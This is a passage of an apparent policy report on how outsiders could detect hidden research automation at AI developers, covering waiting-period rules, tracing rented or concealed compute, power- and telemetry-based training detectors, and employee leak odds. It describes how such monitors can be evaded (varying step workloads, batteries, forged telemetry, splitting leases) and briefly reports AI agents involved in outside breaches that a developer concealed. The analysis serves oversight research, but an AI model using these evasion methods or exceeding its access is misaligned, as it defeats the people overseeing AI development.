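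An observer can test whether the public scores have changed pace, rather than ask whether a schedule looks too neat. Epoch AI fits several curves to past scores and checks how well each predicts scores left out of the fit. On three of its four measures, progress was faster than a single straight line from 2023 would predict, apparently because of reasoning models. If such a test shows no change while internal results keep surprising people, smoothing becomes more plausible.

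### Two proposed rules

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a legal waiting period before a developer may use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. The period would last perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could lengthen it. Anthropic is voluntarily trying a 14-day version. It also postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment.

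Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates what these measures would achieve. A wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027 and covering every small improvement, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. If Anthropic kept to 14 days, the delays would be about two and four weeks, respectively. These figures are all medians from wide ranges. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, multiplies 14 days by six more generations of models and finds the resulting 84 days hopelessly short.

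Amodei calls the six-week postponement "very substantial" by the standards of the race. Lifland's model implies that it delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime, though this may be a slight underestimate. If the estimate is roughly right, the postponement slowed Anthropic's research only slightly and is therefore weak evidence of restraint.

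Outsiders would learn almost nothing from a waiting period, because they don't know when a developer finishes training a model and can't see what the model does afterwards. But Amodei's proposals include evaluators with roughly the access of an employee, who could check both.

Patel would also require the model to be on public release during the wait, so a developer could not use a model to build its successor until the public had been using it for at least 90 days. Brinton proposes a simpler rule, that developers use only publicly released models for internal research. Either rule would change what a steady schedule means. At present a developer can withhold a model and still use it fully in research. Under Patel's rule, withholding a model would slow the developer's own research, so smoothing would hurt an automating company far more than an ordinary one, which is the condition Spence's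 theory sets for a trustworthy signal.

The rule has weak points. Patel would let the public version refuse advanced AI research so that foreign rivals can't use it to speed up their own work, but then outsiders couldn't test the ability that matters most here. A developer might also comply in name only, by charging a very high price or adding safeguards that block much of the model's use. The law would have to define when two versions count as the same model, which is difficult for variants such as Model 2. A company eager to start the 90 days might also release a model before its safeguards were ready.

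Patel answers the last objection by arguing that a company should not let a model build its successor if it can't make that model safe enough for the public. This argument is persuasive for a model that deceives its developer, but less so for one that is dangerous mainly in the hands of criminals. Patel's rule would still help an outside observer more than a waiting period alone, because anyone can check a release date. Inspectors would still have to confirm that no unreleased model was doing research.

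Without any new law, a developer could make its release schedule much easier to interpret by publishing, for each model it releases, the date when most of its employees first had access. Anthropic has already given METR such dates. Outsiders could use them to see whether the delay between internal access and release was growing, and they would reveal nothing about training methods. However, they would not cover models that the company never released.

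## How to trace computing power that is hidden or rented from others

An inspector who wants to confirm that no unreleased model is doing research must first find the chips it could be running on. Outsiders have the same task but fewer powers. Public evidence is fairly good on whether the chips exist, patchy on which company uses them, and very poor on what it uses them for. Outsiders could therefore count every chip a developer uses and still not learn how much of the research its agents do.

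### Chips without a known owner

A secret data centre needs chips that somebody made and sold. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) studies how well inspectors could enforce an international limit on AI development. It uses Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, of which 15.7 million belong to an identified company. Epoch AI attributes another 1.12 million to China, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, which would leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for.

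A million chips is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The real maximum is probably far lower, because a single owner would have to hold every untraced chip to reach a million.

Chip purchases are easier to trace than data centres because few companies make the parts. TSMC fabricates almost all advanced chips, and only three companies make the fast memory those chips need. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also recommend tracking chips over searching for secret sites. They argue that covert data centres may be hard to detect and that better methods of distributed training will let many sites train a model together.

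An observer can know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* project covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. The earlier version that Koopmanschap and Barten used covered only 15% of the chips. Coverage grew because Epoch AI put more work into the search, so most of the remaining 56% is probably uncatalogued rather than hidden.

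### How large a site can be before it shows

Koopmanschap and Barten work out what an observer could see at sites of different sizes if nobody tried to hide them.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Visible from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those of a hospital, hotel or supermarket |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant beside a building of only about 2,000 square metres |
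| 100,000 | 100 to 150 MW | The same on a much larger scale, with a power supply to match |

Cooling towers can reveal larger sites, because a row of them beside a small building is unusual. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A program that searches satellite images for data centres found every site above 10 MW in its test sample but missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10,000-chip limit is based on this one public analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

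Electricity records are of limited help in finding hidden computing power. A utility can spot a 10 MW load that barely changes between day and night, but cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills have similar loads. US officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW. A company that generates its own power can avoid the utility's records, but it needs fuel and, usually, permits.

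Estimates of the electricity needed to run 100,000 H100s vary with the allowance for servers, networks and cooling. Scher and Thiergart estimate about 130 MW. Epoch AI's rule of thumb, that a site draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, gives 140 MW. Newer chips need less electricity for the same amount of computing. Epoch AI lists SpaceX's Colossus 2 at 1,246 MW for computing equipment equivalent to 1.475 million H100s, or about 84 MW per 100,000 before cooling. An observer who applies the older ratio to a modern site's electricity use will therefore underestimate its computing capacity.

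### Disguised and underwater sites

Computing power is harder to trace when a developer deliberately hides it. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could not rule out hidden sites with the computing power of 10,000 to 100,000 H100 chips, although a site at the top of that range would be difficult to hide.

The easiest way to hide computing power is probably to put it in an ordinary industrial building. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) points out that the equipment can arrive in normal shipments and that nobody would notice the staff coming and going. A disused mine with its own power supply would also be easier to run than a site on the seabed.

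An underwater cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would need perhaps 75 to 100 sealed pods. Power and cooling are manageable. Once the cluster is running, satellites usually couldn't detect its heat, because the sea would disperse it, and a listening device would have to be within roughly 5 to 20 kilometres to hear it. But building the cluster would require large steel pressure vessels, which few shipyards can make, and cable-laying ships to connect the power. Only about 60 of these ships exist, and most are trackable.

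Repairs are the main obstacle. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, failures interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, and many common faults need someone to unplug or clean a part by hand. Repairs are less of an obstacle for research agents than for the large training run that Teague and colleagues consider, because a failed chip stops only the agent or small experiment using it. Even so, a private developer would have little reason to accept the expense.

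### How much a hidden cluster could do

These studies assume that the party hiding chips is a determined state. A private company depends on chip sellers, lenders and local officials whom it can't order to keep quiet, so it would probably struggle to hide more than a few tens of thousands of H100-equivalents at one site.

Even 100,000 H100s would be a small part of a leading developer's total. Epoch AI calculates from the power capacity OpenAI has disclosed that the company has about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, so a secret site of 100,000 would add 6%. Such a site could still train a capable model. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations per chip per second, the rate used earlier for training runs, it would complete 10^26 operations in about 29 days. According to Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, whose December 2026 post was cited earlier, most of the Claude models released that year took fewer operations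 than that. A site of 10,000 H100s would need more than nine months to complete 10^26 operations.

A developer that wants to hide research automation doesn't currently need a secret data centre. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats finding hidden data centres as a separate task from accounting for work at known ones. A treaty would require both, because a state whose declared sites were inspected would have a motive to build others. AI developers face no such inspections, so they can run research agents in publicly known data centres. A secret site would become more attractive if a developer had to pause its research or publish audited compute figures.

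### Tenants, subtenants and resellers

Some developers normally rent their compute. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, cloud partners own virtually all the capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use. OpenAI rents from Microsoft and Oracle, among others. An observer who discovers another lease therefore learns almost nothing about whether either company is automating its research.

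Only a few companies rent out computing power on a very large scale. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Specialised data-centre firms, often called neoclouds, rent out AI chips and offer few other services. The chips are their main asset, and they own many of the ones they rent out.

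The company that rents chips from their owner may not be the one that uses them. McKinsey's *The evolution of neoclouds and their next moves* explains that large cloud companies pay neoclouds a premium for ready-to-use capacity, which they can then supply to their own customers. The neocloud CoreWeave disclosed before its 2025 stock-market listing that Microsoft had provided 62% of its 2024 revenue, but investors did not learn whose models were running on the chips Microsoft paid for. A developer can also rent through a subsidiary or buy capacity from a reseller that has leased it from somebody else.

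The public data in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* track who owns compute but not who uses it. In September 2026, the group added separate estimates of how much compute five leading developers use, described in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The estimates are particularly uncertain for Google and Meta, which run many other services on their own chips.

### An example with eight landlords

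Suppose a developer wants to use 200,000 H100-equivalents for research without outsiders noticing. At Scher and Thiergart's rate of about 1.3 kW per H100-equivalent, this hardware would draw about 260 MW. A single new site of that size would need a major power connection, and analysts would soon be studying it in satellite images.

If the developer rents the same capacity equally from eight providers, each supplies 25,000 H100-equivalents and about 33 MW. A 33 MW load is still visible, but it belongs to a provider with other customers. Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site has room for 769,000 H100-equivalents, so the developer could move in and occupy about 3% of it without changing anything about the building.

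The rent is harder to overlook. Anthropic's first contract with SpaceX worked out to about $3,850 per chip per month, though the price per H100-equivalent would be lower if some of SpaceX's chips are more powerful than an H100. At $3,850 per chip, renting 200,000 chips from eight landlords would cost roughly $9.2 billion a year, or $1.15 billion for each landlord. That is less than half a percent of Microsoft's annual revenue, which exceeds $280 billion, but 23% of the revenue of a neocloud that takes in $5 billion a year.

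US accounting rules require a listed company to disclose how much revenue it gets from any customer that provides 10% or more of its total, but not the customer's name. A developer that wants to avoid appearing in its providers' accounts would therefore rent from the largest ones, where its contract is more likely to fall below 10% of revenue, or sign much smaller contracts with many more neoclouds.

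An innocent developer would also rent computing power from several providers. When chips are scarce, one provider may not have enough, and using several lets the developer bargain over price and keep working if one of them fails.

### Work that can be split up

Research agents are easy to divide among sites because they mostly exchange text, which takes only a few bytes per token, and agents at different sites seldom need second-by-second updates from each other. Small experiments also divide well, since each can run entirely on one group of chips and return a short table of results.

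In the largest training runs, by contrast, thousands of chips work on the same model and must repeatedly combine their corrections to it. Suppose the model has a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and each site has to send a two-byte correction for every parameter after each step. Each site would then have to send 2 terabytes per step, which would take 160 seconds over a link that carries 100 gigabits a second, whereas a whole training step inside one data centre often takes about a second.

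When training is split across several sites, engineers can reduce the delay by compressing the corrections to the model that the sites exchange, or by exchanging them less often. Scher and Thiergart warn that such methods might let clusters of around 5,000 chips carry out a large training run together. This would probably be slower than training at one site, but it might suit a developer that cared more about secrecy than speed.

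Scher and Thiergart also propose a control based on the same difference. Inspectors would divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections within each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow links could carry text for customers but not the corrections for a large training run. Research agents could still work almost as well behind those links, and experiments small enough to fit in one group could still run almost as well too. The control is designed to stop secret training, and it would do little to stop research automation.

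Running agents and the many small experiments they start is the work likely to grow most under research automation, and it is also the easiest to spread across several computing providers. But providers offer different chips, and engineers have to adapt the software to each kind. A developer that rents from eight companies also has to put copies of its best model in all eight companies' buildings, which gives thieves more places to steal it from. A developer that is secretive mainly because it fears theft may prefer a few sites it can guard closely.

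### Why research looks like serving

Researchers have made good progress on telling training from inference, which means running a finished model. But an observer of research automation needs to tell inference for the developer's own research from inference for customers. Chips run inference both when an agent writes code for an experiment and when a customer asks the model to write code. The model, the software and the pattern of power use can be identical in both cases, and the only difference is who sent the request.

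A sensor placed very close to a chip can identify training. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 930 five-second samples from 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. It recognised training largely by a brief quiet phase when the chip updates the model. Disguising the training cut its speed by 28% to 69%.

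A company that rents out chips might not need a probe, because chips already report their own power use, temperature and activity. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used such readings to identify training with about 98% accuracy, but accuracy fell to about 43% against the most effective disguise. Whoever controls the host computer can also forge the readings.

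One way to detect training is to meter the power of a whole data centre and look for a regular rhythm. In a large run, the chips calculate together, pause to exchange results, and start again about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method that follows this rhythm even as it speeds up or slows down, and that needs only two meter readings a second. In simulations, it detected at least 96% of training runs in five-minute samples, with false alarms in 1% of samples from sites doing inference.

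Kimpson and colleagues found that, of the disguises they tested, varying the amount of work in each training step was the most effective. It hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute samples, but a full day of monitoring detected 87% of the runs. In a small trial, a model trained this way needed 93% more compute to reach the same quality. A battery between the chips and the meter could flatten the power signal without slowing the training, and data centres may install such batteries anyway to protect the grid.

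This method would be valuable for enforcing a ban on large training runs, but it is a poor test for research automation. It looks for one dominant run that takes about 90% of the computers' power. The simulated "innocent" data centre also contained four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs (short training sessions that adjust a finished model), which the method had to treat as background, so a site full of agents and small experiments could easily pass as innocent. The method might also wrongly flag an innocent site, because large batches of inference can have a regular rhythm too.

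The distinction between training and inference may become less useful. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that models become more capable when they use more computing power to answer, and that training and inference could start to look more alike.

### How much work a power bill can hide

A meter is also bad at measuring how much computing took place, because operations differ in how much energy they use. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculate how much undeclared work a company could add to the work it has declared without the total looking too high. If one ignores cooling and other overheads, the limit is:

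hidden work = h × (r_high − r_low) / r_hidden

Here h is the share of the machine's capacity that the declared work uses, r_high and r_low are the most and least energy that one declared operation could plausibly take, and r_hidden is the least energy that one hidden operation could take. For illustration, let h be 0.5, r_high 1.0, r_low 0.7 and r_hidden 0.5. The company uses as little energy as possible on its declared work, but the inspector has to allow for the possibility that the work took the most. The energy saved is enough for hidden work equal to 0.5 × (1.0 − 0.7) / 0.5, or 30% of the machine's capacity. The hidden work also has to fit into the time the declared work leaves free, which it does here because half the time is free.

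In tests on Nvidia A100 chips, Kimpson and colleagues found that, in the worst case, power readings could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the chips' capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because the hidden work may use less precise numbers, which the chips process faster. A schedule designed to match the expected energy use hid at least 41%. An inspector who could rerun the declared work under the same conditions could cut the undetectable amount to about 6%, but an outsider with only an electricity bill cannot do this.

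### What a landlord can tell

A company that rents chips to an AI developer has better information than satellite images or utility records provide, but most of it is about quantity, such as how many chips the developer has, when they are busy and how much power they draw. Customers use AI more during working hours, so a cluster that serves them should be less busy at night, while research agents can work around the clock. A constantly busy cluster is therefore a sign of internal work, but a weak one, because many developers fill quiet hours with training or discounted batch jobs for customers.

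Network traffic is weak evidence of what a rented cluster is doing. The cluster's owner can measure how much data enters and leaves, but the developer normally encrypts it and may route customers' requests through its own servers. Serving text also adds little traffic. OpenAI's business customers were using about 15 billion tokens a minute in 2026. At four bytes each, that comes to 8 gigabits a second, which one ordinary data-centre link can carry. Moving training data or copies of a model can easily outweigh customer traffic, so the total may not show whether a cluster serves millions of people or none.

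A cloud provider's bills usually show chip-hours, storage and the length of the lease. The provider charges the same whether the developer uses an hour to serve a customer or to run a research agent. A provider knows more if it also sells the developer's models through its own cloud service, as Amazon and Google do with Anthropic's, because it can compare how much computing power those customers used with the capacity the developer rents. The remainder still includes what the developer uses for direct sales and for every kind of research, so this is a smaller version of the residual calculation, with better data.

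A landlord could look more closely. It owns the building, so it would not have to ask a government for access before attaching the kind of probe that Gargiulo and Kulp used. But tenants pay for confidentiality, and a cloud company that spied on them would lose business.

### Who else has a record

| Record-holder | What the record can show | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Buyer, chip type, number and delivery date | The buyer is often the landlord |
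| Landlord | Tenant, chips, hours and payments | Little about purpose, and the tenant may be a reseller |
| Landlord's lenders | The leases that secure the loan | Usually private |
| Landlord's public filings | Large customers, sometimes with price and length of lease | Large landlords can leave out small contracts |
| Developer's accounts, if listed | Total spending on compute and future commitments | No count of chips and no list of uses |

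Many filings named Anthropic while it was still private. One was the stock-market prospectus filed on May 20, 2026 by SpaceX, which rents computing power to Anthropic. According to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*, SpaceX disclosed the lease's monthly price, its end date of May 2029 and the site, Colossus 1 in Memphis. SpaceX had good reason to disclose these terms, because its AI business had lost about $2.5 billion in a quarter and the lease showed investors where future income would come from.

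Smaller cloud providers, such as neoclouds, have similar reasons to disclose their customers. McKinsey describes a contract with a large cloud company as a "stamp of credibility" that helps a neocloud attract investors, and a contract with a famous AI developer probably helps in much the same way. A developer can demand secrecy, but a provider that wants to raise money would give up this advantage by agreeing.

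Lenders to neoclouds also need to know about the tenants. Contrary Research explains that AI chips lose value too quickly to be good security for a loan, so these lenders rely on the tenants' contracts instead. The neocloud often places those contracts in a separate company set up for the loan. Lenders rarely publish the contracts, but if the neocloud sells bonds, the documents for investors may describe the main tenant.

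Filings are incomplete even when they name the tenant. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* reports that an earlier draft gave a cost of $2.7 million per megawatt for building two clusters at Colossus 2, and that SpaceX removed the figure before publication. Analysts could have used it to estimate how much computing power SpaceX's spending would buy.

### Rules that make landlords identify their customers

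Some researchers want cloud companies to check who their customers are, as banks must. Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, told the US Commerce Department that rules on cloud computing could be more flexible and precise than export controls on chips. In January 2024 the department proposed requiring US cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those that train certain large models. The rule would not have covered an American developer renting computing power in the United States.

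In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required operators of large clusters to identify any customer, including domestic ones, buying enough compute to train a very large model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. SB 53, the narrower law that followed, has no such requirement.

Even proposals for international treaties often leave this out. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight and found customer checks for compute providers in only two.

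This kind of rule would help most with subsidiaries and resellers, provided landlords had to identify the final user and not just the company that signs the lease. An agency would also need to add up each customer's leases across providers. In the example above, each of the eight landlords would report a tenant with 25,000 H100-equivalents, and only an agency that received all eight reports could see the total of 200,000. The agency would still not know what the chips were used for unless the rule required tenants to report it.

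### More witnesses who each know less

Renting computing power can make it easier for an AI developer to hide research, because it avoids a new building, a new power line and years of construction. But each provider also knows about the rental and could disclose it.

Renting computing power from several companies instead of one makes it more likely that at least one contract will be disclosed. Suppose each company has a 5% chance per year of revealing its contract, through a filing, a leak or a lawsuit, and that these chances are independent. With one company, the chance of disclosure over three years is 14%. With eight, the chance of at least one disclosure is 34% in the first year and 71% over three years.

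If a developer splits 200,000 H100-equivalents equally among contracts with eight landlords, an observer should expect to learn of only about one contract over three years. That contract would reveal 25,000 H100-equivalents at a landlord with other large customers. It would look like ordinary business, and it might well be. If the developer used a single landlord instead, disclosure would be less likely, but it would reveal all 200,000.

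Neither arrangement hides the cost from a publicly traded developer's investors. Rent of $9.2 billion a year is about half of Anthropic's annualized spending on compute in the first half of 2026. A publicly traded developer would have to include rent that large in its accounts even if no landlord disclosed it. An observer can compare the developer's total compute bill with the contracts that landlords have disclosed. A large difference suggests the developer has other suppliers, although short leases and chips the developer owns could also explain it. A private developer is harder to check this way.

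Renting computing power is an easy way for an AI developer to hide where its work happens, and sometimes who is doing it, but a large, costly total is difficult to hide for long. The companies that rent out the computing power can do little to expose what it is used for, because most of them don't know.

Only the developer is certain to know how much compute it uses in total and what for, so an observer should ask it directly whether it uses any compute outside its published figures, including through subsidiaries, resellers or contractors that do research on its behalf. Dean and Larsen recommend that companies state explicitly in their compute disclosures that they are not using outside compute to evade the count. This would make evasion riskier, because a developer that can now hide a lease by not mentioning it would have to lie in writing, and any company it leases from could have the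 contract that disproves the statement.

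## How many people must keep the secret, and who would be believed

Companies that rent out chips rarely know what a developer does with them, but the developer's own employees do. A company whose research still involves hundreds of people probably couldn't hide research automation for long, because somebody on its staff would talk. This is less certain once agents do most of the work, and outsiders might not believe an employee who did talk.

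### The argument that somebody would talk

The argument usually has five steps:

1. A company needs hundreds of technical staff to speed up its research on a large scale.
2. These employees would know about the speed-up, because it would change their own work.
3. Each of them has some chance of telling an outsider, deliberately or by accident.
4. Among hundreds of people, at least one leak is therefore very likely.
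5. One leak is enough for the public to find out.

The fourth step is simple arithmetic. Suppose each informed person has the same chance p of leaking in a year, and one person's leak makes another's neither more nor less likely. With N informed people, the chance of at least one leak in t years is:

1 − (1 − p)^(Nt)

If each person who knows the secret has a 1% chance per year of leaking it, independently of the others, a group of 500 has a 92% chance of at least one leak within six months, while a group of 20 has a 10% chance. For the smaller group to reach 92%, each member would need about a 22% chance per year of leaking.

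Leaks aren't independent of each other. A shared grievance may lead several people to talk in the same week, and one well-publicised dismissal may keep hundreds quiet. If leaks cluster, then for the same average p, a period with no leaks is more likely than the formula predicts.

### How likely each person is to talk

Nobody has measured p for AI companies. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) gives the best-known estimate for secrets in general, based on three scandals that insiders exposed. Grimes assumed that each secret had at least a 50% chance of coming out by the time it did, then calculated the lowest p consistent with that assumption.

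| Secret | People assumed to know | Years until exposure | Yearly chance per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, an internet surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA) | 30,000 | 6 | 0.0004% |
| The Tuskegee study, which left Black men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 0.0004% |
| Unsound forensic evidence at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 0.02% |

Grimes applied the lowest rate to conspiracy theories such as a faked moon landing, and concluded that secrets shared by 1,000 people or more quickly become untenable, where "quickly" means over years. By the same calculation, about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with a 5% risk of exposure. Even at the FBI rate, a secret shared by 500 people would have about a 6% chance of leaking in six months. Grimes's figures therefore don't support the claim that an AI company couldn't hide research automation for six months.

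Several readers objected to the mathematics, including Robbins (2017) in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*. In the original version, the chance that a secret had already come out could fall over time as the people who knew it died, which is impossible. Grimes fixed this in a *Correction* (2016), which left the results for a constant number of people unchanged. However, Grimes still treats the yearly probability of at least one leak as if it were the average number of leaks, so the average can never exceed one a year. Under that formula, even a million careless people would have at most a 39% chance of leaking the secret within six months. The error hardly matters for small groups with low leak rates, but it makes leaks from very leaky groups look less likely than they are.

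The data are a bigger problem. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, points out that Grimes used only exposed secrets, since nobody can count the ones that were never exposed. This probably makes p too high. Grimes also counted whole institutions as if everyone in them knew, which makes p too low. If only 300 people had known the scope of PRISM, the same method would give a p of about 0.04%, a hundred times the published figure. Nobody knows which error is larger.

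The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, gives another rough estimate. It led to more than 1,500 investigations of unauthorised disclosures, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014). History News Network's *The Time a Cleveland Newspaper Divulged the Manhattan Project* puts the number of people involved at about 130,000. Over roughly three years, that is about one investigation a year for every 260 people, or a p of about 0.4%. Most of those people did not know what they were building, so the rate among those who did may have been quite different.

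AI companies may leak more. Mills's November article on unreleased models drew on more than two dozen people inside Anthropic and OpenAI. If the two companies together employ about 10,000 people, roughly 0.24% of their staff spoke to one reporter for one article. A yearly p of 1% therefore seems plausible for a loosely guarded subject, though people willing to discuss general worries may not reveal a closely guarded project.

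The next table shows the chance of at least one leak in six months at three of these rates.

| Yearly chance per person | 500 people | 100 people | 20 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (illustrative) | 92% | 39% | 10% |
| 0.4% (Manhattan Project investigations) | 63% | 18% | 4% |
| 0.02% (Grimes's highest) | 6% | 1% | 0.2% |

### When AI does the work

Research automation reduces the number of people who need to know the secret. A few scientists could direct thousands of agents, which, unlike employees, don't resign or meet journalists privately. The company can record everything an agent writes, confine it to a closed network and erase its memory of a project. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) notes that closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and ethical objections than closely monitoring people. The company can also divide its remaining staff into separate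 teams, as OpenAI did with Strawberry, so that few people see the whole project.

But outsiders have already noticed some of what agents have done. According to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), OpenAI disclosed its part in the July breach of Hugging Face only after Hugging Face had announced the breach. Reports followed of the German wiki incident and similar ones at an Australian Medicare site and US government agencies' websites. OpenAI kept at least one of these incidents quiet for weeks, until outside investigators found it.

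Each of these incidents left records with an organisation that OpenAI did not control, though none of the agents was trying to warn anyone. A company that replaces researchers with agents therefore has fewer people who might reveal the secret, but more agents that might do something outsiders notice. Confining agents more strictly would make such incidents rarer but would hinder those that need the internet for their work.

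### Who would still have to know

More than 20 people would probably have to keep the secret. Besides the scientists who direct the agents, the engineers who run the data centres can see which jobs occupy the chips. Other staff test the models and guard them against theft. Executives, directors and finance staff approve the spending, and lawyers check what the company tells investors and regulators. If 20 scientists direct the work and 80 people in these other roles understand what the work is, the chance of a leak in six months is 39% when p is 1%.

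N also includes people who no longer work on the project. If a company cuts its research group from 500 to 20, the other 480 still remember agents taking over their experiments. Grimes expected that removing many insiders quickly would cause panic and disunity among the rest, raising p. The months around a large transfer or layoff of researchers are a good time for a journalist to ask questions. A company could avoid this only by keeping the group small from the start, when agents could not yet do the missing researchers' work.

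Employees can hardly miss research automation in their own work, as METR's interviews at Anthropic showed. A company could keep most employees unaware by giving them only weaker models, but those employees would work more slowly. An observer can ask current or recent employees whether ordinary technical staff still get the company's best model. If they have lost access, the company may be limiting who knows what the model can do, or it may just be worried about theft.

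Employees can't tell from their own jobs how fast the whole company is moving. METR found that Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration came from AI, even though they could discuss it with one another. An engineer on a separate team would know even less, and could truthfully report that agents write all the code without knowing whether agents also choose the experiments.

Accounts from several teams are therefore much more useful than an account from one. To enforce an international ban on certain AI research, Scher suggests that developers periodically submit statements from at least five employees in different divisions, each confirming that no banned research is under way or planned. For research automation, the employees could instead describe who chooses the experiments in their division. The auditor should pick the employees, because the company could otherwise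 choose people who know very little.

### Accidental leaks in 2026

The clearest leaks about an unreleased model in 2026 came from Anthropic's own publishing system, not from whistleblowers. On March 26, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model* that close to 3,000 unpublished files linked to the company's blog were open to anyone who knew how to request them. The system made every uploaded file public unless somebody marked it private. The files included a draft blog post about Claude Mythos. After the leak, Anthropic confirmed to Fortune (2026) that it was testing the model with early customers and that the model was the most capable it had built.

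Five days later Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its coding tool, by uploading the original code along with the finished program to a site where developers share software. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*, put the leak at around 500,000 lines. A security researcher examining the code found further evidence that a new model was coming. Anthropic blamed human error both times. It had also exposed Claude Code's source in a similar way in February 2025.

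Reducing the number of people who know a secret may do little to prevent accidental leaks. Anthropic had three in about 14 months, or roughly 2.5 a year. If one in ten revealed something about research automation, the chance of at least one such leak in six months would be about 12%. That is slightly higher than the chance that at least one of 20 informed people would talk in the same period, if each had a 1% chance of talking per year.

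But these accidents all happened because the company was preparing to publish something. A company that kept its best model for internal research would write no launch announcement for it and would have fewer drafts and product files to expose, so such accidents would become rarer.

Both leaks indicated that a stronger model existed, but neither revealed how much of Anthropic's research was being done by AI. Such leaks are also about as likely at a company where people still do the research as at one that has automated it, because any software company can misconfigure a website.

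### A silence that gave a secret away

Even well-kept secrecy can give outsiders a clue, because they may notice that researchers have stopped publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov, an expert on nuclear fission, searched the scientific journals for papers on the subject. According to the Linda Hall Library, he found that nobody in England, the United States or Germany had published on it for two years. He wrote to Stalin that the Germans and the Anglo-Americans must both be working on a fission bomb.

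Flyorov's inference was good because fission had been an active field and the papers had stopped in several countries at once. The war had given many physicists other work to do, but that could not easily explain why a whole subject had disappeared. Flyorov also knew the field well enough to notice missing papers.

Even so, the silence didn't show Flerov how far each country had got. It looked the same for the American project, which produced a bomb three years later, and for the German one, which Soviet scientists later found had made little progress. His reasoning didn't guarantee him a hearing either. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* notes that the physicist Igor Kurchatov did not reply to an earlier letter, and that it is unclear whether Stalin saw the one addressed to him.

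If one AI company stops publishing, that is weak evidence that it is hiding automated research, because companies often stop for commercial reasons. The evidence would be stronger if, within a few months, several companies stopped publishing papers on how AI agents choose experiments but kept publishing on related subjects. To notice this, an observer would need a count of earlier papers by topic, preferably from before anyone suspected secrecy. Even then, the companies might have stopped only to keep valuable methods from competitors.

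### Whether anyone would believe a warning

Hagen shows that one leak often isn't enough, which weakens the argument that somebody would talk. In 2006 Mark Klein, a technician at AT&T, alleged that the telephone company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data. The press reported it and Congress got involved, but little changed. Two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also revealed relevant information, with little effect. Edward Snowden succeeded in 2013 because he had documents.

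Seven years is far too long for a warning about research automation to take effect if the most important advances happen within months. So an observer can count only the leaks that come with convincing proof. If one leak in ten has such proof, p for convincing leaks is 0.1% rather than 1%. The chance of a convincing leak within six months is then 22% for 500 people, compared with 92% for a leak of any kind. For 20 people, the chance of a convincing leak is 1%.

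An AI researcher who raises the alarm also has to compete with constant hype. Anthropic and OpenAI already tell the public that AI is speeding up their research, so an anonymous post that repeats this is unsurprising and hard to check. Readers who see frequent false rumours also learn to ignore true ones.

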